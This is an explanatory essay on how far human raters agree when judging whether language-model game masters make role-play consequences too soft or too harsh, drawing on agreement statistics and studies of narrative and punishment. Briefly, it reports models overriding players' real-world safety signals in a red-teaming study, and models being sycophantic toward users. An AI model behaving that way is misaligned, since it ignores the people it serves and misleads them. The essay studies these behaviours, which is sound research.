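# Rater disagreement about how severe role-play outcomes should be, and what it means for claims that models soften consequences

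## The judgement raters make and the claim it is used to support

Interactive role-play is a form of storytelling in which one participant decides what a character tries to do and another decides what happens as a result. Its best-known form is the tabletop role-playing game, such as Dungeons & Dragons, where a few players each play one character and a game master controls the rest of the world. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes the game master's job as preparing a story, keeping it coherent and, most of all, improvising around players who can try anything within the rules. *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs* (Femia, 2025), a study of players' complaints about bad game masters, lists more duties, including setting the tone and providing consequences for players' decisions.

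Game masters have a lot of freedom in choosing consequences, because dice often determine whether an attempt succeeds but rarely what happens when it fails. If a character fails to climb a wall, the game master might decide that they slide back down with scraped hands or that they fall forty feet.

Language models now make that choice too. Berlaimont and colleagues built a system in which a model runs an entire simplified Dungeons & Dragons adventure, and nine experienced players tried it. AI Dungeon 2, an earlier text game, has no dice, so whatever the model narrates is what happened. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that even in systems with more components around the model, a generative game master's account of an action is still an interpretation of its consequences.

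An *outcome* here is what the narrator says happens to a character as a result of an action or event. A researcher can show a rater an outcome, along with the kind of story the scenario names (the *stated genre*) and anything the player has said about tone and risk (the *user preference*). The rater then judges the outcome too soft, correct or too harsh. People usually collect these judgements because they suspect that a model makes outcomes too soft and want to test whether it does.

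### The train jump

In a grim investigative horror story, for example, the player says before play begins that characters may die. Later, the player's investigator is chasing a suspect through a moving train. The suspect jumps off, and the investigator leaps after him without looking at the ground or waiting for a bend where the train might slow. Here are three ways a narrator could continue.

- **Bruises:** the investigator rolls down the embankment, gets up sore and hatless, and the chase continues.
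- **Broken leg:** the investigator lands badly, breaks a leg and watches the suspect escape.
- **Death:** the fall kills the investigator.

(Trains are a natural test of a game master. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, illustrate their benchmark with a player who announces a leap over one and a safe landing, though they test only whether models call for a dice roll, which models failed to do in about 9% of the cases that required one.)

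Four raters could judge these three outcomes differently. Ana considers what happens to real people who leap from a train at speed. They break bones or die, so she finds bruises too soft and would accept either of the other outcomes. Ben considers how horror stories work, with characters suffering for their mistakes over time. He wants a lasting injury, and thinks a death from a misjudged jump would be a waste so early in the story. Carla thinks the player's permission for characters to die meant very little if a blind leap from a train doesn't kill one, so she finds even the broken leg too soft. Dev reads the same permission as covering deaths that the story has built up to. He thinks the dread comes from whatever the suspect is running towards, and a broken leg would put the investigator in hospital for weeks, removing the character from the story almost as surely as death would, so he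 prefers the bruises.

| Rater | Bruises | Broken leg | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | too soft | correct | correct |
| Ben | too soft | correct | too harsh |
| Carla | too soft | too soft | correct |
| Dev | correct | too harsh | too harsh |

All four raters understood the scenario, and no outcome gets the same verdict from all of them. Yet they would all rank death as the worst outcome for the investigator, followed by the broken leg and then the bruises. That ranking concerns *outcome severity*, which is how bad the outcome is for the character, whether or not it is fitting. The *appropriateness verdict* concerns how well that severity fits the stated genre and user preference. If the same leap happened in a light adventure, the severity of each outcome would stay the same, but the verdicts would shift. The lost hat would be almost required, and the death that Ana and Carla accepted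 would probably seem too harsh to both of them.

The raters rank the outcomes in the same order but disagree about which are severe enough. A *rater threshold* is the lowest severity that a given rater calls "correct" rather than "too soft". Ana's and Ben's thresholds are at the broken leg, Carla's is at death, and Dev's is at the bruises or somewhere below them.

Measuring severity can't replace the raters' verdict, because players don't consistently prefer mild outcomes and good drama doesn't always need harsh ones. According to *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* (2025), a journal editorial, the risk of a bad outcome often drives engagement with these games, and many players seek out painful experiences. But *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) describes a podcast game in which an AI-designed adventure ended in a nearly unwinnable fight. The fight overwhelmed the party,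 and the players immediately complained that they had no agency at the climax.

Stating preferences in advance helps, though people often do it badly. Of the 303 stories about nightmare game masters that Femia collected from Reddit, 76 explicitly described expectations that differed widely and that the group had not properly communicated. Femia sought out games that had gone wrong, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in ordinary games. Even a clear statement can leave much open to interpretation, as in the train jump example, where Carla and Dev disagree about what "characters may die" permits.

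### Agreement beyond luck

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same verdict on the same outcome. The four raters above form six pairs, and each pair has three outcomes to compare, which makes 18 comparisons. The verdicts match in six of them. Raters who picked verdicts blindly, in the same overall proportions as these four, would match about as often. *Chance-corrected agreement* accounts for this by setting perfect agreement at 1 and the agreement expected by chance at 0, so the train jump scores roughly 0. Kappa and alpha are the common measures. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. Two raters who each say "too soft" nine times in ten will match more than 80% of the time without reading anything. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a researcher and a *model judge*, a language model that gives verdicts in place of a human rater,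 coded conversations for sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. They matched 94.7% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64. Three human raters who looked for sycophancy in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) mostly answered yes, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.11.

### From one verdict to a tendency

Suppose a character jumps from a train, the model narrates only bruises, and every rater calls the outcome too soft. Their agreement is a finding about that one outcome. People sometimes walk away from such falls, even in grim fiction, and we would expect a game master to break a leg on some jumps but not all. *Consequence softening* is a systematic tendency to give milder outcomes than the genre and the user's preference call for, so supporting that claim requires looking at many outcomes across many scenarios.

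The other difficulty is that raters have to supply the standard behind the words "call for", and adding more scenarios doesn't remove it. Suppose a model makes every reckless leap end in a broken leg. Carla would conclude that the model softens consequences, Dev would conclude that it is too harsh, and Ana and Ben would find no fault with it. A study that hires one of them, or averages over several without checking how far they agree, could report any of these results as a fact about the model.

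### Why people suspect softening

The suspicion comes from how companies train chat models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful, avoid harm and give answers that people prefer. A habit of pleasing users might well carry over into fiction, where a player who announces a leap generally hopes to land it. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that models may treat a player's statement as a writing prompt to accommodate, when they should treat it as an attempt and decide its outcome.

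Older evidence points the same way. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 film synopses from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each from a reworded title, the opening situation and the genre. Trained annotators, three to a story, then sorted 440 of the synopses into seven arcs according to how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall. Two unhappy arcs were much rarer in GPT-4's stories than in the human ones. A steady decline ("Riches to Rags") made up 14.6% of human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while a fall, a recovery and a final fall ("Oedipus") made up 9.3% and 1.7%. A steady rise from misery to success was more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of human stories.

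This is a solid result about a model from 2023. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on arcs was 0.62, far above the zero expected by chance, and each machine synopsis took its genre from a human one, so differences in genre can't easily explain the gap. Asking for a sad story also did not reliably produce one. When Tian and colleagues requested particular arcs, GPT-4 produced "Riches to Rags" in only 33% of attempts, but "Oedipus" in 64%. One annotator, reading machine-written stories in a later part of the study, complained that the authors were "unwilling to put characters in real risk".

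That complaint is very close to consequence softening, but it was a remark in an interview. The annotators labelled the shape of a plot and did not judge whether a happy ending was too happy for its genre. A synopsis also has no player whose decisions have consequences or whose preferences could be considered.

Later work extends the evidence beyond GPT-4 but doesn't close that gap. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 32B, continued the same published short stories. For stories from *The New Yorker*, an automatic classifier found conflict in about 47% of the model's sentences before its later training and about 7.5% afterwards, compared with about 20% in the human originals. This ties the change to the later training more directly than a comparison of GPT-4 with people could. On conflict and surprise combined,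 the finished model fell about 21 percentage points short of the *New Yorker* stories, but only six or seven short of the two collections of less literary stories. How mild the model looked depended heavily on which human stories it was compared with, which is a reason to be wary of any single number for softness.

In November 2025, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested role-play itself with a benchmark of villain portrayal. The benchmark used 800 fictional characters from 325 scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Model judges then listed every inconsistency with the character and graded each from 1 to 5. The score started at 5 and fell with the total of those grades, with an extra penalty for the worst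 lapse and a small allowance for longer dialogues.

Average scores fell at each step: 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for the flawed but good, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop is between the second and third levels, where characters begin to act for themselves at others' expense. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has since added support for that explanation. Five open models also scored lower on immoral characters, and in a separate comparison of training stages, the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points after preference training.

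A model can score poorly as a villain through too much violence as well as too little, because the score measures fidelity to the character. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model softened the villain. In one of Yi and colleagues' scenarios, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their duel of wits into a shouting match, with insults, threats and shoving, and it lost points partly for the aggression. Neither this benchmark nor the story-arc study asked raters whether an outcome fitted a stated genre and a player's stated preference.

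There is also some reason to doubt that models share one tendency. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, gave three models the part of an undead fantasy king, with written rules that included staying menacing, never breaking character and easing off at once if the player gave a real-world safety signal. Simulated players then applied pressure likely to make the models break those rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, more often failed the other way, overriding the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations respectively, which does not fit the claim that models let players off lightly.

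## How far raters agree in the closest published studies

No published study appears to report how often raters agree that a role-play outcome was too soft, correct or too harsh for a stated genre and user preference. The closest in subject are studies of models acting as game masters. Chen and colleagues tested calls for dice rolls and treated each case as having one right answer. In general feedback on the system built by Berlaimont and colleagues, most players said that the model kept to the theme of the adventure, and most also said that their choices had only a slight effect on the adventure. Neither study reports anyone grading how badly things went for the characters.

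Someone planning such a study therefore has to estimate agreement from related tasks, such as judging whether a story works as an example of its genre, whether a reply plays down something serious, or how severe a harm is. When raters judge single items in these tasks, most chance-corrected agreement scores fall between 0.2 and 0.6. Agreement on whether an outcome is appropriately severe will probably fall in the same range, and towards the lower end if raters are untrained, because they have to judge both how bad the outcome is and how bad it should be. This is a rough guess, partly because the studies measure agreement in different ways.

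### One set of ratings, several figures

A higher agreement coefficient in one study does not mean that its raters agreed more than those in another. The choice of measure can affect the coefficient a great deal, as the ratings in *Spoiler Alert*, a study of suspense, show. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked five humanities experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of six model-written stories held its tension. They published all thirty ratings, so anyone can compute agreement in several ways.

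| Measure, all from the same thirty ratings | Value |
|---|---|
| Pairs of raters who gave a story the same score | 50% |
| Pairs of raters within one point of each other | 80% |
| Alpha, recomputed from the published ratings | 0.56 |
| Average rank correlation between two raters (1 means the same order) | 0.57 |
| Reliability of one rater's score | 0.68 |
| Reliability of the average of all five scores | 0.92 |
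| Alpha, as published | 0.93 |

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the stories rather than from the raters. It is much higher for the average of five raters' scores than for one rater's score, because some of the raters' quirks cancel out.

The published alpha of 0.93 does not match the published ratings. For those ratings, the standard formula gives 0.56 if it treats the scores as ordered categories, as Sui and colleagues intended, and 0.65 if it treats them as evenly spaced. The published figure is very close to the reliability of the five raters' average score, so it may measure that rather than agreement between individual raters. A reader who took 0.93 as the alpha would greatly overestimate how closely individual raters agree.

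Even 0.56 may overstate agreement, because Sui and colleagues chose the six stories to range from very predictable to very unpredictable, and they acknowledge that such a spread raises the coefficients. Including a few outcomes that nobody could call fitting would have the same effect in a study of role-play.

### Fit to genre and tone

The closest figure for the "stated genre" part of the verdict shows low agreement. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces of writing on several qualities, including "genre effectiveness". On that quality, their exact agreement was 33%, their scores differed by nearly one point on average, and alpha was 0.21.

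These raters judged a whole piece rather than one event in it, and no player had told them what to aim for. Raters might agree more on a narrower question. But this panel's agreement was low throughout, and genre was one of its better results. Alpha was 0.23 for craft, 0.08 for characterisation and 0.04 for originality.

People agree much more about which genre a story belongs to. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compared human labels on 100 samples. The labels matched 80.6% of the time on genre (nine options) and 84.6% on tone (humorous, somber or neutral). On yes-or-no checks of quality, such as whether a story was complete and followed its prompt, they matched 96.7% of the time on average.

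Solati Dehkordi and Lampos attribute the difference to genre and tone being more subjective. That is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it because they include matches that happen by chance. If raters used the three tones equally often, 84.6% agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected figure of about 0.77. If 95% of the stories passed a quality check, 96.7% agreement would correspond to only about 0.65. Correcting for chance might therefore shrink the gap or even reverse it.

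People seem to find it fairly easy to identify a genre, but raters in a role-play study don't have to, because the scenario names it. They only have to decide what the genre requires.

*Incongruent Positivity* (2025), a study of emotional support, comes closer to the idea of softening. Annotators read replies to people who had described a problem and marked whether each reply was dismissive, minimising or unrealistically positive. Like "too soft", these labels mean that a reply treats something bad as less bad than it is. Agreement was consistently high when the person's concern was mild. It fell when the concern was severe, especially for replies written by a language model, and the overlap between annotators' labels for misguided positivity was then only about 0.48, where 1 means identical labels.

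If the same thing happens in fiction, raters will agree less about grim horror than about light adventure. That would be a problem for claims that models soften consequences, because people suspect softening most in grim stories. The comparison is loose, though, because a distressed person's request for help has no genre, and annotators may hesitate over a real crisis in a way they wouldn't over a fictional character's injury.

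*Incongruent Positivity* concerns replies, while *Words Like Knives* (2025) concerns what happens to characters. Its raters read simulated conversations between people in conflict and judged the emotional impact of individual turns on a three-point scale. Pairs of raters agreed 78% to 79% of the time, and alpha was 0.42 to 0.46. These figures are a useful comparison for outcome severity because the appropriateness verdict also has three options and the raters were judging how strongly a turn affected a character. Agreement would probably be lower if they also had to judge whether that effect was appropriate.

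### Noticing softness and judging excess

Calling an outcome "too soft" involves noticing that it is mild and judging that it should be harsher. Some evidence, mainly from the co-writing study *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, suggests that raters find the noticing easier. The study's three raters reached a kappa of 0.63 on "tone policing", defined as moderating the emotional register of a text, often by softening intense expressions. Their chance-corrected agreement on sycophancy was only 0.11.

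The study offers two explanations for the difference. The first is that tone policing has recognisable signs, such as a forced shift to neutral language, while sycophancy means *excessive* agreeableness, and the raters disagreed about what was excessive. The second is that 22 of the 24 outputs were sycophantic by majority vote, and such lopsided answers lower kappa. Both may have contributed, but 24 outputs are too few to tell how much.

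The higher figure is also fragile. Only five outputs counted as tone policing by majority vote, so if a rater had changed their mind about one or two of them, the kappa could have moved a lot. The raters were the study's three authors, who had met beforehand to agree on criteria, and all of the outputs came from one model. The test also differed from role-play. The user asked the model to rewrite a character's dialogue as slang, and the raters judged whether it toned the language down, not how severe the consequences were for a character.

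Other studies complicate the idea that people disagree because they are judging excess. In *FIGS* (2026), three trained raters graded the severity of sycophancy on a four-point scale, using a list of rules that a model might break. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.57 to 0.71. That partial credit makes a direct comparison with 0.11 unfair, but the result shows that people can reach respectable agreement about degrees of sycophancy when told in detail what to look for.

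Conversely, raters can disagree about whether something is there at all. In a second task for Sui and colleagues, three of the five experts read predicted endings for the same six stories and judged whether the main event in each prediction occurred in the rest of the story. Two experts judged each of the 600 predictions, following instructions that told them to be strict and gave five worked examples. The two experts agreed on 70.5% of the predictions, and kappa was about 0.40. Lopsided answers can't explain this kappa, because the two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time.

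Most of the gap between this 0.40 and the published 0.93 for whole stories disappears with the recomputed alpha. The remaining gap is between answers to two different questions, one of them asked about only six deliberately varied stories, so it doesn't show that people agree about stories and disagree about details.

A study of disability-related harm gives mixed support to the distinction between presence and excess. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) recruited four raters with personal experience of disability. Each of 525 model responses went to two of the four raters, who labelled it harmful or safe. They agreed on about 73% of the responses, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest for responses that could cause physical harm and for stereotyping, and lowest for pity, with a kappa of 0.09. A response that tells a blind person to touch a hot pan is dangerous on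 any reading, but each reader has to decide when sympathy becomes pity. However, agreement was also very low, at 0.18, for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), which is more a matter of absence than of excess.

Agreement may also depend on how much text a rater has to weigh. *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that play a civilian in a tense encounter with a police officer. Two experts, a police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention specialist, read 60 complete conversations (12 scenarios, each played by five systems) and rated many aspects of realism from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.73. It was 0.84 for whether the model stayed in its role, 0.82 for whether the speech sounded natural, and lowest, at 0.58, for whether the character's emotions developed realistically across the whole scene.

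Hasan and colleagues expected this, since a rater can spot an unnatural line on its own but has to remember the whole conversation to judge its arc. These conversations averaged about 190 turns. Raters could have the same difficulty with outcomes. Dev, one of the four raters of the train jump, accepts deaths that a story has built up to, so his verdict on any death depends on what came before it.

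This study is among the closest here to role-play, because the model speaks as a character and the raters judge how that character responds to events. Its average agreement of 0.73 is still higher than we should expect for verdicts on appropriateness. Before rating, the experts practised together on four other scenarios and settled their differences over the criteria. The systems' average scores also ranged widely, from 2.11 to 4.28, so many of the judgements must have been easy.

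Overall, the evidence only suggests that people agree more on whether something is present than on whether there is too much of it. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* and some of the disability results fit this claim, but the ratings of predicted endings count against it.

### Order and level

There is better evidence that raters agree more about which of two things is worse than about how bad either is. In a separate task, all four raters recruited by Kim and colleagues assessed the 175 prompts used to test the models. They graded severity as mild, moderate or severe in three respects: how urgently someone would need to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Alpha for these ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. They also rated each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.63.

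The raters used the harmfulness scale very differently, with one rater's median score at 2 and another's at 4. But when Kim and colleagues averaged each rater's scores within their twelve harm categories, the raters ranked the categories almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The verdicts on the train jump follow the same pattern.

The 0.99 comes from the harmfulness ratings, so it doesn't show that rankings were equally consistent for all three kinds of severity. Each category's score is also an average over 10 to 32 prompts, which removes much of the disagreement about individual prompts. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater gave the highest scores to categories connected with their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with four nearly identical rankings.

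*FIGS* supports the same conclusion with less averaging. Its raters scored the severity of sycophancy on a four-point scale. They chose the same score only 53% to 55% of the time, but were within one point 92% of the time. Two people choosing at random would be that close about 63% of the time, so the raters did much better than chance, but 92% is less impressive than it sounds.

The same measure would be nearly useless for a three-way verdict. Two raters would count as "within one point" unless one said "too soft" and the other said "too harsh", so raters answering at random would meet that standard 78% of the time.

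Direct comparisons can produce high agreement even in role-play, because a lenient rater and a strict one can still agree about which of two performances is better. For *EvolvingWorld* (2026), three raters assessed 60 role-play simulations, and the researchers worked out which of two models each rater preferred. On overall quality, at least two of the three raters agreed every time, and kappa was 0.8. But these raters were judging general quality, and kappa would also be high if one model in each pair was plainly worse. Nobody has shown that people would agree as well about which of two models gives harsher outcomes.

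The evidence that raters agree more on order than on level comes from several tasks and is fairly convincing. It is less helpful for a claim about softening, because that claim concerns level. Raters who agree only on a ranking can tell whether one model is softer than another, or softer than a human game master, but not whether it is too soft.

Even a simple count of bad responses can shift depending on how researchers handle disagreement. In *DisaBench*, 17.5% of the responses that both raters labeled the same way were harmful. The figure rose to 23.6% when Kim and colleagues included the disputed cases, which a fifth person had decided. The three models stayed in the same order, with Llama 4 Maverick the most harmful and Phi-4 the least. The percentage of outcomes that a study reports as "too soft" is likely to be similarly unstable.

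### Single items and averages

The best-supported pattern is that raters agree more about averages than about single items. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in role-play. Ten models played 100 different characters in conversation with a simulated user, and three annotators scored ten-turn sessions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as staying in character and moving the story forward.

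After Zhang and colleagues averaged each annotator's scores for each model, the averages correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 between pairs of annotators, and the annotators' rankings of the models correlated at 0.79 to 0.88. The correlations were this high even though the models' overall averages were close together, between 2.96 and 3.38.

The correlations were lower on individual sessions. Zhang and colleagues call them "moderate" but give no coefficient, reporting only that the chance of getting such correlations by luck was below one in a billion. With around a thousand sessions, a correlation of about 0.2 would meet that threshold, and 0.2 is weak for two people judging the same session. So agreement was clearly better on models than on sessions, but we can't tell by how much.

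Correlation also doesn't capture the kind of disagreement that matters most here. If one annotator scored every session a full point lower than another, their correlation would still be 1. Carla and Dev could therefore have a correlation near 1 despite their disagreement.

Averaging helps partly because each rater's odd reactions to particular sessions tend to cancel out over a hundred sessions. This pattern should therefore carry over to outcomes more dependably than the others. Differences in threshold don't cancel out, because a rater's threshold shifts all of their verdicts in the same direction.

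*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* gives the most encouraging example for someone expecting poor agreement. Its raters had an alpha of 0.21 on genre, but their scores still showed a difference between two ways of giving a model instructions. The 100 pieces they scored formed 50 matched pairs, in which a model wrote one piece from complete instructions and the other from instructions that arrived a few at a time. The pieces written from complete instructions scored higher on genre in 30 pairs, lower in 15 and the same in 5. Their average advantage was 0.35 points, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.61.

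These raters hardly agreed on the score of any particular piece, but their average scores still differed between the two ways of giving instructions. A comparison of a model's outcomes with a human game master's could work the same way, given enough scenarios. The disagreement widened the interval, though, so even after 300 ratings the true advantage could have been almost nothing or more than half a point.

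## Why two careful raters give different verdicts

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all read the train jump closely, yet no two of them gave the same set of verdicts. Careful raters can disagree about how bad an outcome is, how bad it should be, what the genre demands, how much weight the player's preference should get relative to the genre, and what the outcome will lead to. The same rater may also answer differently on different days. Anyone running a study needs to know which of these is happening, because a clearer question fixes only some of them. Each tends to produce its own pattern in the ratings, which helps to tell them apart.

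That list assumes that all the raters are answering the same question, and they may not be.

### What raters take "correct" to mean

Grizzard, Fitzgerald and Francemone (2020), in *Validating a Set of Retribution Narratives for Use in Media Psychology Research*, tested 15 short stories in which somebody does wrong. Each story has three possible endings, in which the victim forgives the wrongdoer, punishes them in proportion to the offence, or punishes them more than that. Readers saw the endings as increasingly severe, and expected to enjoy them more, as the endings went from forgiveness to excessive punishment. But they preferred the ending with proportionate punishment.

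Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories* describes an earlier experiment by Grizzard's group. In one story, somebody steals $50 from a co-worker. The victim either buys the thief a coffee, steals a $50 bottle of whiskey from the thief, or takes the money back and downloads pornography onto the thief's work computer. The 184 students were most likely to say they liked a story when the punishment was proportionate. They expected the excessive punishments to be the most fun to watch, and they found the stories of forgiveness the most meaningful.

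The "best" ending depends on whether a researcher asks what people like, what they would enjoy or what they would find meaningful. Two raters with identical tastes could give opposite verdicts on the train jump if one took "correct" to mean "the most fun" and the other "the most fitting".

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller found that readers' verdicts varied with how they defined "kitsch". They took ten prize-winning pieces of very short fiction and had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each from a summary of its premise. In a pilot study, 60 readers said which story in each pair was kitschier, without knowing who had written them. The readers also explained in their own words what "kitsch" meant, and those explanations fell into camps that voted in opposite directions. The AI stories' overall share of 50.7% therefore doesn't show that readers saw no difference or were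 guessing. In the main study, 101 new readers chose one of four definitions before they began.

| What the reader took "kitsch" to mean | Readers | Votes for the AI story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |
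| All readers | 101 | 59.5% |

The total of 59.5% doesn't describe any of these groups, and it would have been different if the study had recruited more people who think kitsch means bad writing. A headline figure for how often a model is "too soft" could depend just as much on which raters were recruited.

Readers picked their own definitions, so the groups might have differed in other ways too. Even so, they seem to have disagreed about what the word meant rather than about which stories they liked. Readers preferred the AI story about two-thirds of the time, and that preference did not differ significantly between the four groups.

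When raters disagree because they use different definitions, their verdicts split roughly evenly, and the raters fall into groups by definition once they explain their reasoning. This kind of disagreement is among the easiest to reduce, because a study of role-play can give every rater the same definition. Klinge and colleagues let each reader choose one because they wanted to compare the definitions.

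### How bad the outcome is

Raters can agree on what "correct" means and still see different outcomes in the same passage. When the investigator breaks a leg, Ana sees a broken bone, which heals, while Dev sees a character who is effectively out of the story. Another rater might hardly care about the leg and think the real disaster is losing the suspect.

Research on media violence suggests that it is normal for careful raters to disagree. Potter and Tomasello (2003), in *Building upon the Experimental Design in Media Violence Research*, argued that experimenters should record how viewers interpret what they see. Tamborini, Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Violence Is a Many-Splintered Thing*, found that viewers' perceptions of a film predicted how violent they thought it was at least four times as accurately as an objective count of its violence did. That comparison somewhat overstates the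 advantage of perceptions, since the same viewers supplied both the perceptions and the judgement. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about grading outcomes by counting injuries.

To find out which perceptions matter, Tamborini and colleagues then showed 462 students previews of four invented films or video games that varied in how graphic, realistic and justified the violence was. From the students' ratings, they estimated what share each feature contributed to how violent a preview seemed. Justification contributed the most, about 39% for both films and games, and violence that seemed less justified seemed more violent. Realism contributed 31–34% and graphicness 26–29%.

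The exact shares may not be reliable. Most of the students watched video previews, and their average violence ratings for the four previews ranged only from 4.59 to 5.00, so the shares partly divide up a very small difference. The students also found all of the previews fairly graphic, so graphicness varied too little to have much effect.

If the main finding carries over, though, it is a problem for role-play studies, where raters are supposed to judge the severity of an outcome without considering its fit. A rater who thinks the player was reckless to leap blind may see the broken leg as milder than a rater who thinks the leap was brave, because their judgements of fit have influenced their judgements of severity.

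A researcher can check whether raters read the outcomes differently by asking how bad each outcome is before asking how bad it should have been. If raters rank the outcomes differently on severity alone, they are reading them differently. The four raters of the train jump all rank the outcomes the same way, but they might space them differently. Dev thinks a broken leg is nearly as final as death, while Ana would probably place it closer to the middle of the scale.

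### How bad it should be

Suppose the raters agree about all of that. They can still disagree about whether a broken leg is bad enough.

Raney and Bryant (2002) offer a useful explanation of this in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*. They argue that someone watching a crime drama decides, perhaps without noticing, what punishment the crime deserves. The viewer compares that punishment with the one on screen, and enjoys the story more the closer they match. Viewers also accept some difference between the two, which Raney and Bryant call a "latitude of acceptance". In their example, a juror who thinks murder deserves the death penalty might accept life imprisonment without parole, but not ten to fifteen years with a chance of parole after five.

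A rater threshold is the lower edge of that latitude. At the upper edge, "correct" turns into "too harsh", and raters can differ at either one. Ana and Ben, for example, have the same threshold, but Ana's latitude includes death and Ben's doesn't. Two raters can also have the same ideal but different tolerance. The less tolerant one will say both "too soft" and "too harsh" more often, and the two raters' average verdicts could still be identical.

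Raney and Bryant suggest that a person's ideal severity depends on punitiveness, meaning support for severe punishment, and vigilantism, meaning approval of private citizens who punish wrongdoers themselves. They think empathy also matters, mostly by affecting how viewers feel about the characters. Grizzard and colleagues compared five traits and concluded that vigilantism, empathy and sex, but not punitiveness, were the most useful for explaining differences between readers.

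Raney and Bryant tested their theory on only 71 people, who watched an eight-minute film in which a college basketball star attacks his elderly coach, is wounded in a scuffle with a security guard and gets two years in prison. Sympathy for the coach and a belief that the player deserved his punishment each predicted enjoyment, and together they accounted for 21% of the variation in it. That supports the idea that viewers care whether a punishment is deserved. The test did not measure anyone's ideal punishment or latitude of acceptance, so those parts of the theory remained a proposal, though a very plausible one.

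The best-known experiment on the subject is older. In 1975, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed children a fairy tale about two princes who are meant to share a kingdom. The bad prince locks the good one in a dungeon and takes everything, and the good prince then escapes. Each child saw one of three endings:

- **Mild:** the good prince forgives his brother and shares the kingdom with him.
- **Equitable:** he banishes his brother and threatens him with the same dungeon if he returns.
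- **Harsh:** he has his brother bound and driven out of the kingdom, on pain of death.

Four-year-olds preferred the harsh ending, while seven- and eight-year-olds preferred the equitable one. Drawing on theories of moral development, Zillmann and Bryant argued that young children take a severe punishment as proof that the crime was severe, so a harsher punishment always seems fairer to them. Older children can judge the crime for themselves and want a punishment that fits it.

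If that is right, two groups can watch the same events and consistently prefer different endings. But the result did not hold up well when Lewis (2012), in *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives*, repeated the experiment with 305 children aged four to ten. The original film no longer existed, so Lewis rebuilt the story from the published description and correspondence with Bryant. This time both age groups enjoyed the mild ending most. On a five-point scale, the older children rated it 0.66 points above the equitable ending and 0.93 above the harsh one.

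Lewis also asked whether the bad prince had been punished too little, just enough or too much, a question very close to the appropriateness verdict. On a scale from 1 (too little) to 3 (too much), the average answer was 2.38, so the children leaned towards "too much". The older children thought the mild ending, in which the villain gets half a kingdom, had about the right amount of punishment.

The published mean and standard deviation imply that about 55% of the children who answered said "too much", 28% said "just right" and 17% said "too little". The children had seen different endings, but the ending accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Age group accounted for about another 2%, so nearly all of the variation was between children of similar ages who had watched the same ending.

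Some of that must be confusion. The question is hard for a small child, and nearly three in ten gave no answer Lewis could use. Adults would surely do better. But Lewis wrote the equitable ending to be the fair one, and most of the children thought it went too far. So when someone writes a mild, a fitting and a harsh version of an outcome, raters may not recognise which is which.

### Agreeing about the offence, but not the penalty

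Adults are better at judging how bad an action was than at choosing a penalty for it. The standard evidence is *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), a study of punitive damages, which is money that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same study in less technical terms.

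The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person read ten cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. The cases came in 28 versions, which varied in the size of the company and sometimes in the harm done. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely it deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum of money.

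Sunstein and colleagues then simulated juries of twelve people by computer and took the middle answer of each jury as its verdict. They had one set of juries judge all 28 versions, then repeated this with a fresh set. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. In one case of serious harm by a large company, the 95% bounds on the simulated awards were $500,000 and $15 million.

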